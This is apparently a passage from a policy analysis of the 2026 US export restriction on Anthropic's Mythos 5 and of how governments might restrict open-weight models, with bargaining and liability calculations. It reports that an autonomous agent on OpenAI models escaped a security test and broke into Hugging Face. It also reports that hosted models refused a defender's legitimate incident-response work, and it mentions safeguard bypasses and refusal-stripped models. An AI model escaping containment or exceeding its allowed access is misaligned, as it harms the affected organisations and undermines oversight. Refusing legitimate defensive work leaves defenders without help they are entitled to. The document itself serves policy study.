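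Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $90 million a day from all its products. The ban covered only two models, both three days old, so each day of it probably cost Anthropic a modest part of that amount in lost sales.

Anthropic's planned stock market listing was a bigger worry. When Lutnick lifted the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value after listing from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one forecaster's financial model, but they suggest that the ban hurt Anthropic mostly by making very bad outcomes more likely.

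The government's losses were harder to count. Defenders in the United States and allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws, and a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. They call this a response to the ban, but Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the ban can have affected only the timing and the advertising.

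Some of these losses also gave the government little reason to hurry. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the loss of trust abroad will outlast the ban. If most of that damage happened on the first evening, a deal on day 5 would have prevented little more of it than a deal on day 18. Analysts should separate damage already done from losses that grow each day, because only the growing losses press a negotiator to settle sooner.

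**What each could do without a deal.** Anthropic could keep selling its older models, go to court, or build a system for checking nationality and reopen to Americans. In Rubinstein's framework, an alternative like a lawsuit improves the developer's terms only if it's worth more than the deal on offer. With the numbers above, a lawsuit worth 10 changes nothing, because the developer is already getting 19. A case that might take months was probably worth little to a company about to list its shares. The government also had some reason to avoid court, because if it lost, it could no longer use the same tool against any other developer.

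The government could also leave the ban in place and use other suppliers. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic months earlier over military uses of its models. During that dispute, it wrote that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). That made it easier for the Pentagon to wait, but was less help to the agencies that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems.

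In Rubinstein's model, both sides know each other's losses, so they agree on the first day, but the June dispute lasted eighteen days. Private information is the usual explanation for such delays. Officials couldn't see how much a stronger filter would cost Anthropic or how long the company could hold out, and Anthropic couldn't be sure what evidence officials had. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used the bypass, but Anthropic told the publication that officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

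A short calculation shows how this causes delay. Suppose the government can demand strict terms, worth 80 to it, or mild terms, worth 50. A desperate developer would accept the strict terms because another week offline would hurt it more than the terms would. A patient developer would refuse, and a week later the government would settle for the mild terms, worth 45 by then. If the developer is desperate with probability *p*, the strict demand is worth 80*p* + 45(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 50 whenever *p* is above one seventh. Above that point, the government opens with the strict demand even if it thinks the developer will probably refuse, and a patient developer spends another week offline.

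The work Anthropic had to do may account for most of the eighteen days. It had to review Amazon's evidence, train the new filter and let testers at Commerce's AI centre, CAISI, try it. That would have taken time even if the two sides had agreed on everything on 13 June. An analyst should ask how long the promised work takes before reading a delay as a sign of toughness.

### Why it may have settled quickly

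Several features of the dispute favoured a quick settlement. Both sides were losing something each day. The complaint concerned a specific technique that Anthropic could block. CAISI could test whether the block worked, so officials didn't have to take the company's word for it. The two sides could settle in stages, starting with access to Mythos 5 for organisations the government already trusted. Because the model was still on servers Anthropic controlled, Lutnick could reimpose the ban after lifting it, so he risked less by agreeing.

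One episode can't show which of these mattered, because they were all present at once. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the reversal to another cause, that users could find comparable abilities elsewhere. But Anthropic had made that argument on the first day without success, and officials gave way only after the company had built the new filter and made its commitments. That order of events is consistent with the patch having mattered, but also with officials already wanting to back down and using the patch to do so without admitting a mistake.

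To separate these explanations, an analyst would need cases that differ in one respect. For example, if a government kept a similar ban on a developer that had patched its model but planned no listing, that would suggest the listing mattered in June. Until there are such cases, eighteen days is a poor forecast for the next dispute. It shows that a quick settlement is possible when all these conditions hold.

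### What other developers could learn

On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. It had delayed the full launch at the government's request. The law firm Steptoe puts the group at about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House, and says the list isn't public and nobody can apply to join. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

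A limited release made sense for OpenAI, which had just watched Anthropic's shutdown. A developer that starts with 20 customers and expands has less to lose from a shutdown order than one that must cut off everybody. But OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release even without Anthropic's example, because President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, before the dispute, inviting developers to give the government early access to their strongest models.

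AI developers might also benefit from checking their customers' nationality, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them to consider. Such checks could have let Anthropic keep its American customers during the ban, reducing its daily losses and helping it negotiate better terms. But a ban would then have done less damage in the United States, so the government might have been more willing to impose one. The checks benefit a developer only if the better terms outweigh any greater chance of a ban.

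Some developers might also tell the government less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned of this after the order, according to Nolan. Companies that find flaws in one another's models might hesitate to report them, now that one report has led to a worldwide shutdown.

All these lessons are hard to apply because nobody outside the government knows what led to the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*, distinguishes two tests that officials might use. Under an incremental test, they restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, while under a capability test they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. Hoefer notes that the capability test is easier to administer and would cover nearly every leading model. CAISI already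 tests such models, but the government hasn't published which results lead to which restrictions.

In the example, a developer who treats a ban as final should release if the chance of restriction is below 0.75. Without a published standard, the developer can't estimate that chance well. It may hold back a harmless model, or release a dangerous one because the last similar launch went unpunished. The best argument for deciding case by case is that officials can't write a good standard for abilities they haven't seen yet, and may act too late if they wait for proof. This justifies some discretion, but not keeping the reasons for an order secret after officials issue it.

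Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to draft part of a standard. Their proposal scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, at least by Anthropic's own tests. A government could reasonably want someone other than the developers to score bypasses.

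### When the weights are public

Legally, export controls fit model weights better than they fit hosted access, because the weights are the technology itself. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far not been subject to export licensing.

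Publishing a model's weights changes the bargaining even more than it changes the law. Suppose Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5 on 9 June and officials had called on the 12th. Anthropic could not have offered to withdraw the model, and users with their own copies could have left out the new filter. A promise to report malicious activity would have been worth little, and staged access for 100 trusted organisations would have been pointless.

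The developer would still have had two things to offer, help with defence and promises about later models. It knows the model well and can use it to find flaws before attackers do, share what it finds, and lend staff and computing power to the people writing patches. It can also promise, for example, to let the government test the next model before release or to keep that model's weights private. The government can't enforce such a promise by switching anything off, so the promise's value depends on whether the developer expects to deal with the same officials again.

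Delay also hurts the two sides unequally. A developer that hosts its model loses customers every day the model is off, while a developer of open weights may lose little, because people keep using the model during the talks. The government faces new harm each day that defenders go without help. By Rubinstein's reasoning, the open-weights developer should then get the larger share of whatever a deal is worth. But that deal is worth less than one over a hosted model, because no agreement can remove the copies already released.

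## Estimate whom a restriction would slow down

Since no agreement can remove the copies already released, a government that restricts open weights mostly delays access to them. The total fall in access, such as the number of users a ban removed, is the wrong measure of success because delaying a criminal group reduces harm while delaying a hospital's security team increases it. An analyst should therefore estimate the delay separately for sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders.

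Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminal groups, have other ways to get a similar model. They can steal weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

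Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and attack when it's easy. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that open weights let them carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't, while states, which are already capable, mainly gain speed and scale.

Defenders vary the most. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports the NCSC's warning that poorly secured organisations are falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI. Most defenders obey the law, so a ban can stop them from using a model even though they could download it in an afternoon.

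### How long each group waits

Commey compares four policies for a laboratory with a new AI model: offer only hosted access, give the model to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Commey's analytical model is designed for this release decision, so using it to judge a restriction on weights that are already public requires changing some of its terms.

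Commey assumes that, under a restriction, each group waits an exponentially distributed time for an adequate substitute (a model good enough for the task). The chance of finding one in the next month is then the same however long the group has already waited. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

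If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose attackers could steal a model at a rate of 0.30 a year and get one from a foreign release at a rate of 0.65 a year. The combined rate is 0.95 a year, so the average wait is 1.05 years. Stopping all theft would lengthen the wait only to 1.54 years.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 per year for defenders, so defenders wait 1.43 years on average. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data.

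Access today usually matters more than access in five years, so Commey discounts the future. With an illustrative discount rate of 0.1, access a year from now counts for about 10% less than access today. Call the attackers' rate *a*, the defenders' rate *d* and the discount rate *r*. The attackers' advantage, in discounted years of access, is

(1/*r*) × [*a*/(*a* + *r*) − *d*/(*d* + *r*)].

With the baseline rates, the bracket is 0.905 − 0.875, and dividing by the discount rate of 0.1 gives an advantage of about 0.30 years. The advantage falls to 0.18 years at Commey's own baseline discount rate of 0.35, but it is positive at any discount rate if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

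The total delay is misleading because it includes the delay to defenders. By the same arithmetic, attackers lose about 0.95 discounted years compared with immediate access for everyone, and defenders lose about 1.25. An official who added these up would report 2.2 years of delay, but more than half of that would fall on defenders.

An analyst can also ask who will have the capability by a given date. After two years of restriction, attackers have an 85% chance of having it and defenders have a 75% chance. Open access raises both to 100%, so it adds 15 percentage points for attackers and 25 for defenders. This comparison assumes the AI model is equally useful to both. If the model is more useful for attack, open access still adds more capability for defenders at two years as long as the model is at least 61% as useful to them as to attackers.

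### Attackers with no substitute

These figures leave out opportunistic attackers, and including them can reverse the conclusion. If these attackers have no substitute for the model, open access raises their chance of having the capability from 0 to 100%.

Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm if they all had the model, and defenders would prevent 100 units if they all had it. At two years, defenders would then prevent 25 more units under open access than under the restriction, and sophisticated attackers would do 15 more, for a net gain of 10. But the restriction stops nearly all opportunistic attackers, so it is better if they would do more than 10 units of harm with full access, a tenth of what sophisticated attackers would do.

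Attackers probably have substitutes for a restricted model. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers reportedly combined ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the tools rapidly try weak passwords and exploit other simple weaknesses, not new software flaws. People who attack this way already have adequate models, so restricting one more would hardly delay them.

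A model that is good enough for guessing passwords may be useless for harder attacks, such as writing a new browser exploit. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's account of joint British and American government tests. An analyst should therefore estimate waiting times separately for each kind of attack. If opportunistic attackers find substitutes for a given attack at a rate of 0.2 a year, open access adds 67 points for them instead of 100, and the harm needed to justify the restriction rises from about 10 to 14.

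### When open release is better

Commey also derives a threshold for the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Above that rate, open release is better than keeping the model hosted. Two totals make the threshold easier to follow. Let *H* be the discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Let *G* be the net gain from everything else that open release changes. This includes the benefits to ordinary users and the extra protection from defenders, minus opportunistic misuse and the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights.

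Keeping the model hosted only delays sophisticated attackers, so it averts a fraction *r*/(*a* + *r*) of *H*. Open release is better if *G* is larger than that amount, or in other words if *a* is above

*r* × (*H* − *G*)/*G*.

With *H* at 100, *G* at 10 and a discount rate of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 a year. Commey's baseline rate for attackers is 0.95, just above the threshold, so open release is slightly better. If more opportunistic misuse reduced *G* to 5, the threshold would rise to 1.9, and open release would be better only if sophisticated attackers found a substitute within about six months on average. If *G* is zero or negative, no rate is high enough to make open release better. If *G* is above 100, open release is better even if sophisticated attackers never find a substitute.

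Safeguards affect *G* in two ways. They may deter casual misuse, although sophisticated users can remove them from open weights, and they hinder legitimate defenders. Publishing with safeguards is better than publishing without them only if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they hinder and any other benefits they reduce.

The threshold assumes that harm rises in proportion to capability. In a fuller version, where large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, hosted access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

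In Commey's simulations, whether hosted access was best depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers switched to substitutes. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers reduced the share of cases where hosted access was best from 25% to 13%. Debates about withholding models often focus instead on whether China or Russia will get the capability anyway.

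### Adapting the model to weights already released

After release, some members of each group already have copies. Suppose half of the sophisticated attackers and a fifth of the defenders downloaded the weights before a ban. At the baseline rates, the ban would still deny the capability to 7.5% of the attackers and 20% of the defenders two years later.

A ban also can't undo the loss from being unable to recall the weights, so an analyst should drop that loss from *G*, which makes leaving the model available look better than it did before release. The ban may itself change the rates. When a file moves to a foreign site, criminals can download it there, but a hospital can't if its lawyers forbid using the model.

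Commey's assumption that the groups find substitutes independently is harder to defend here, because a new open-weight model reaches everyone on the same day. If such models arrive at a rate of 2 a year, in addition to the baseline routes, and the ban doesn't cover them, the attackers' advantage from the restriction falls from 0.30 discounted years to about 0.03, or 11 days. If rival models keep appearing that quickly, restricting one of them delays nobody for long, and the decision depends mainly on the restriction's economic and political drawbacks.

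### What is left of a head start

A developer can give defenders a model before releasing it publicly. The idea comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, often after 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets this protected period and a maker who then decides when to release a patch. It finds that makers typically patch more slowly than is best for society, so the planner should shorten the period to hurry them. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. Software defenders with early access to an AI model may likewise work more slowly if their head start has no end date.

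Landolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI laboratory that chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. When both sides got the same model at the same time, improving it from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed defenders' losses. Attackers had working exploits sooner, but users installed patches no faster. Giving defenders the model 24 weeks early brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

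The 24-week figure is a rough estimate. The best head start was 12 weeks when the game had one software flaw instead of two, and both figures depend on an assumed penalty for delay. The models' abilities are also rough estimates, which Landolt and colleagues got by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and convert benchmark results into weekly success rates. Their finding that some head start is better than immediate release is more robust. It held in 80% to 95% of runs in which they varied those abilities.

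They assume, however, that attackers can't find a substitute during the head start. Commey's model includes that risk. If selected defenders install protection at a rate *m*, the chance that they do so within *t* years and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute is

*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*t*)).

At Commey's baseline, where *m* is 2.5 a year, a 168-day head start succeeds 58% of the time. If attackers find substitutes in six months on average, that falls to 49%. From there, an unlimited head start would raise it only to 56%, whereas doubling the speed at which defenders install fixes would raise it to 69% with the same 168 days. So speeding up installation can do more than withholding the model for longer.

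Once the weights are public, attackers can use the model too, which ends the period of exclusive access. Defenders may still benefit from earlier warning, because those who watched closed models during the four to seven months that AISI measured had some idea of what was coming. A ban after release can't add to that warning.

Patches also keep their value where someone has installed them, though elsewhere they can help attackers, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

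Governments and developers can also give defenders priority help, including staff, computing power and access to stronger hosted models. Access to a model better than the published one can restore some of the lead that protected defenders in the game Landolt and colleagues studied. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman advises companies to apply for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme before an attack, so that their security teams already have permission to use OpenAI's models for incident response. OpenAI benefits if they apply, but the advice to arrange access early is sound. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the organisations that need to fix them. It has begun taking reports, but Commey found no published figures on how quickly fixes followed.

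### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the agent had done. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company didn't name the models. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* calls them leading American models, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

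The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

This case shows that a well-funded defender with access to the best hosted models can still lack an adequate substitute for open weights when it needs one, which is a good reason to reject any estimate that treats hosted access as a full replacement. A ban on Chinese models that week might have slowed the investigation, unless another open-weight model could have done the work.

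One case can't show how often hosted models refuse such requests. It also can't show how much GLM-5.2 contributed, because nobody repeated the analysis with other models. Hugging Face is an unusual defender, since it has expertise and hardware that a small hospital lacks and its business depends on open models. The refusals may also be fixable, as OpenAI later added the company to its Trusted Access programme. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that defenders vet a model before an attack and have it ready to run.

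The breach is even weaker evidence about whether open weights help attackers, because the agent turned out to be running on OpenAI's own models, which no restriction on published weights would have stopped. The models had escaped from a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main one was an internal research model and that they were operating with reduced safeguards.

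### What to estimate

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured. The table puts them in terms of a restriction and adds a seventh, the number of copies already in circulation.

| Quantity | Possible evidence | Sign of a bad estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated attackers to get an adequate substitute | Intelligence on theft and resold access; tests of rival models on the same task | It equals the gap between two models' release dates |
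| Time for defenders to get a substitute they can lawfully use | Surveys of hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers | One average covers a large bank and a village clinic |
| Time from access to working protection | Records of when users installed patches | The clock stops when someone writes the patch |
| Harm by opportunistic attackers who depend on open access | Incidents before and after earlier releases | It rises in step with downloads |
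| Protection that extra defenders add, compared with the harm attackers add | Fixes contributed by outsiders; costs of attack and repair | Every extra user counts as a defender |
| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how long an exception takes | Providers' logs; practice drills | It rests on the Hugging Face case alone |
| Copies each group already has | Download records; reports from security companies | It is zero for a model released months ago |

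Release dates are easily mistaken for the dates when attackers can use a model, because they are the easiest data to find. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the time until a comparable open-weight model existed. A criminal gang may need longer to get such a model running, especially one the size of Kimi K3, or it may have bought resold access to the closed model on the first day.

An analyst should also report how much opportunistic harm would reverse the recommendation. In the example above, it would change if opportunistic harm were only a tenth of the harm sophisticated attackers could do, and few analysts could rule that out.

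## Predict how hosting sites and cloud companies will respond

How long attackers and defenders wait for a restricted model depends largely on distributors. The US government can't give orders to the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot, and even a cooperative developer can do little about published weights. American download sites and cloud companies are easier to reach, so officials turn to them, as in the proposal to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. For the same reason, Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

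Lawyers call this approach gatekeeper liability. *Gatekeepers*, a 1986 article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, sets out four conditions for it. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoers, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to stop them. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop them reliably, whatever alternatives they have, and the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect them at a reasonable cost. The first two conditions plausibly hold for open-weight models, whose criminal users are often anonymous or abroad. The other two are doubtful, and whether they hold depends on the kind of distributor.

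### What each distributor controls

| Distributor | What it controls | How easily users can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | Who can fetch a file from it, but nothing afterwards | Easily, if another site has a copy |
| Cloud company that runs the model | Every request | Easily for a hobbyist, slowly for a business with data and contracts there |
| Code repository | Software for running or altering models | Very easily, because the files are small |
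| Peer-to-peer network | Nothing, since users send files to one another directly | There is no company to leave |

A cloud company that runs a model has much more control over how it is used than a download site does. A cloud company that only rents out chips has less control, because it may not know which model a customer is running.

Code-hosting sites will probably do little. The largest, Microsoft's GitHub, allows "dual-use" material, which helps both attackers and defenders, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Even then, it usually just requires people to log in to see the material. It lifts restrictions when it can and doesn't try to remove every copy. Peer-to-peer sharing has no host that a government could order to remove files, though a government can pursue the websites that list them or the users themselves.

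### Wait, remove or screen

A download site can wait for an official order, remove models when someone reports them, or screen every upload. Suppose people upload 100 dangerous derivatives in a year. The site would remove 10 of them if it waited for orders or 60 if it acted on reports, and it would catch 90 if it screened every upload. Each dangerous model left up costs the site an average of *L* in fines and damages. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and all the numbers are invented.

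| Response | Dangerous models left up | Checking cost | Loss from users leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an order | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90*L* |
| Remove on notice | 40 | 5 | 5 | 10 + 40*L* |
| Screen all uploads | 10 | 35 | 15 | 50 + 10*L* |

Removing models when they are reported is cheaper than waiting once *L* is above 0.2, but screening everything becomes the cheapest option only when *L* is above about 1.33. If a court would award $10 million for each dangerous model, the site would start removing reported models when it thinks there is a 2% chance of having to pay, but wouldn't screen everything until that chance is about 13%.

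The law can also leave a site with no financial reason to screen models. Suppose it exempts from damages any site that removes models when notified, as American copyright law broadly does for pirated files. Removing models on notice then costs the site 10 however large the damages are, while screening still costs 50. To predict what the site will do, an analyst therefore needs to know about any exemptions as well as the size of the penalty.

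The work of checking uploads depends on how many there are and how hard it is to recognise a dangerous one. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a method for finding models without safeguards by starting from a few known ones and following their links to other models and training data. That would let software do a first pass with little human work, but a person would still have to decide whether a model without safeguards was dangerous.

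Hugging Face also worries about losing users. Its head of public policy, Irene Solaiman, said the platform has to be permissive towards contributors, according to the French technology site Clubic. Platforms could let only verified members publish, but that would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Solaiman was discussing break-ins at AI platforms rather than dangerous uploads, but checks on contributors would drive people away in either case.

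### Removing too much or too little

The response that is best for the site may be bad for everyone else. Suppose a model is worth 20 to the public, but the site gets only 1 of that because most downloads are free. If the model is dangerous, hosting it adds harm of 100 on the same scale. The public is then better off without the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 20%.

Under strict liability, the site pays for the harm a model causes even if the site was careful. It weighs a possible loss of 100 against a gain of 1, so it removes any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Many of those models would be useful to security teams. With no liability, the site loses 1 by removing a model and gets nothing back, so it leaves up even a model that is 90% likely to be dangerous, unless it is worried about its reputation.

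Liability of 5 would solve the problem in this example. The site gets a twentieth of the benefit, so if it also bears a twentieth of the harm, it removes models at the 20% threshold the public would choose. No court could measure these shares precisely. A cruder solution is to make a site pay only if it ignored a credible warning about a particular model, but then the site has little reason to look for dangers nobody has reported.

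A host's response can also depend on who owns it. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting models from every developer. A richer owner has more to lose in court, which should make the site more cautious. But Nvidia sells chips that run open models, so it also gains more than an independent site would from keeping them available. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

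### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face's policy bans content designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The policy is recorded in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face says it can also take milder steps when users flag a model as high risk, such as showing it to fewer people, asking for it to be made private or making users request access.

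In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. On 11 November, the same uploader was still offering another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Another uploader's version, advertised for offensive cybersecurity, also remained. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A separate count by NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, found over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, Puresource News reported.

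Hugging Face could have found the 6,500 models with a search, because their uploaders labelled them openly. They are only about 0.2% of everything on the site, so the burden of checking them can't explain why so many stayed up. The company may have doubted that they broke the rules, since removing a model's safeguards isn't the same as designing it for attacks, and defenders use such models to test their own systems. It may also have worried more about losing contributors than about being sued.

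The policy doesn't fully explain the October removal either, since at least one model with similar advertising stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Perhaps people reported only the model that was removed. The site does act on reports in smaller cases. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told a user that the site had flagged a page after a private report, and offered to reinstate it once the user had dealt with the offending material.

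If that guess is right, an official who names one file can expect Hugging Face to remove it fairly quickly, but the site would delay a request to remove every derivative or interpret it more narrowly. One unexplained removal is weak evidence for this. An analyst could test it by recording when people report particular models and whether the site removes those models sooner than similar ones.

Uploaders will also react to removals. After Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models of real people in 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names like "Test model". They also built a website where people could look up a model's original name and find the new copy. If Hugging Face removed every model labelled as unrestricted, uploaders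 would probably stop using the label, which would make screening much harder. The site could recognise exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but even a small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.

Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, not a court. An analyst should therefore ask which companies a host depends on, because one of them could force a removal before any government does.

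### Displacement in film piracy

The Civitai case shows that files moved to another host, but not how many people kept using them. Studies of film piracy are more helpful because some tracked users.

British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 pirate sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) measured the effects using records of the websites that British internet users visited, including a panel of 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks. The blocks applied to nearly everyone, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, it compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had hardly used them, since any change caused by the blocks should have been larger among the heavy users.

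| Blocks | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Use of paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | Down 80–95% | Up at other torrent sites | No lasting rise |
| 2013, 19 sites | Down 80–90% | Down at file-storage sites, no fall at torrent sites | Up by about as much as in 2014 |
| 2014, 53 sites | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% among affected users |

The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from 231 visits a month to 12 after the 2012 block, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. The rise was much smaller than the fall, but visits are a rough measure of how many films people downloaded, because one visit can end in several downloads or none. Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked better than blocking one because people were less likely to know another site they trusted. Finding a new site took effort and risked a virus,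 so some people paid for a legal service instead.

The rise in paid streaming is the more reliable result, because heavy users' visits to unblocked pirate sites were already falling before the 2014 blocks. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) therefore make no claim about how much of the later fall the blocks caused. They disclose in *Website Blocking Revisited* that their research centre receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, though the industry is unlikely to have wanted the finding about The Pirate Bay.

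Closing a single site can work if it stores the files. The US government shut down Megaupload in January 2012, when it held 25 petabytes of data, much of it pirated film. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared 12 countries, where the share of internet users who had used Megaupload ranged from under 2% in the United States to nearly 17% in Spain. After the shutdown, digital film sales and rentals rose more in countries where more people had used the site. Over the next 18 weeks, the studios' digital revenue was 6.5–8.5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

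Blocking The Pirate Bay left files available because the site only helped people find files stored elsewhere. Removing a famous model from one host would likewise leave it available on the dozens of other sites that have copied it. A derivative that exists only on Hugging Face would become unavailable if it were removed, as files did when Megaupload closed, at least until someone who had downloaded it uploaded it again.

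These studies probably overstate how well restrictions would work against attackers. People who pirate films have to find a working site each time they want a new film, but an attacker needs to download a model only once. Film pirates could also switch to Netflix, while an attacker who loses access to one model has no legal service to buy instead and may put more effort into finding another.

Drug dealing on the dark web is a closer comparison in that respect, because its buyers and sellers already accept legal risk. In *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (2017), Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied Operation Onymous, a police operation that closed many of these markets at once in November 2014. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices didn't rise, and the overall effect was limited in time and scope. So even closing many sites at once may not hold back committed users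 for long.

### Are large models easier to contain than films?

Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, hundreds of times the size of a film, which makes it inconvenient to download and host but does little to prevent either. The download takes about 35 hours on a connection of 100 megabits per second, and a site with Megaupload's storage could hold 16,000 copies.

Large models are easier to contain than pirated films in one respect, because running them takes much more computing power. Anyone with a laptop can play a pirated film, but Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips. Running a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards at a workable level would also take enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Most people who want to misuse such a model must therefore rent chips or use somebody else's service, so the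 companies to watch are those that provide the computing power.

But one person with enough hardware can run a model for many others. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that removed GLM-5.3's safeguards and sells access to the modified model without offering the weights for download. A government could shut down such a service at home, and its customers would lose access immediately. If the service were in a country that refused to help, restrictions on American clouds would mostly send it more customers.

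Smaller models also weaken the barrier. In Anthropic's tests, the lighter "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 could also combine known flaws into working attacks. So an estimate of *s* made in the first months after release may soon be too high.

### Estimating the controllable share

We can estimate *s* by dividing the model's expected harm among the channels through which attackers use it. For each channel, we multiply its share of the harm by the estimated fraction of use the distributor would stop and the estimated fraction of the stopped harm that would not continue elsewhere. Adding up the results gives *s*. Here is an invented example for an American restriction on a large foreign model.

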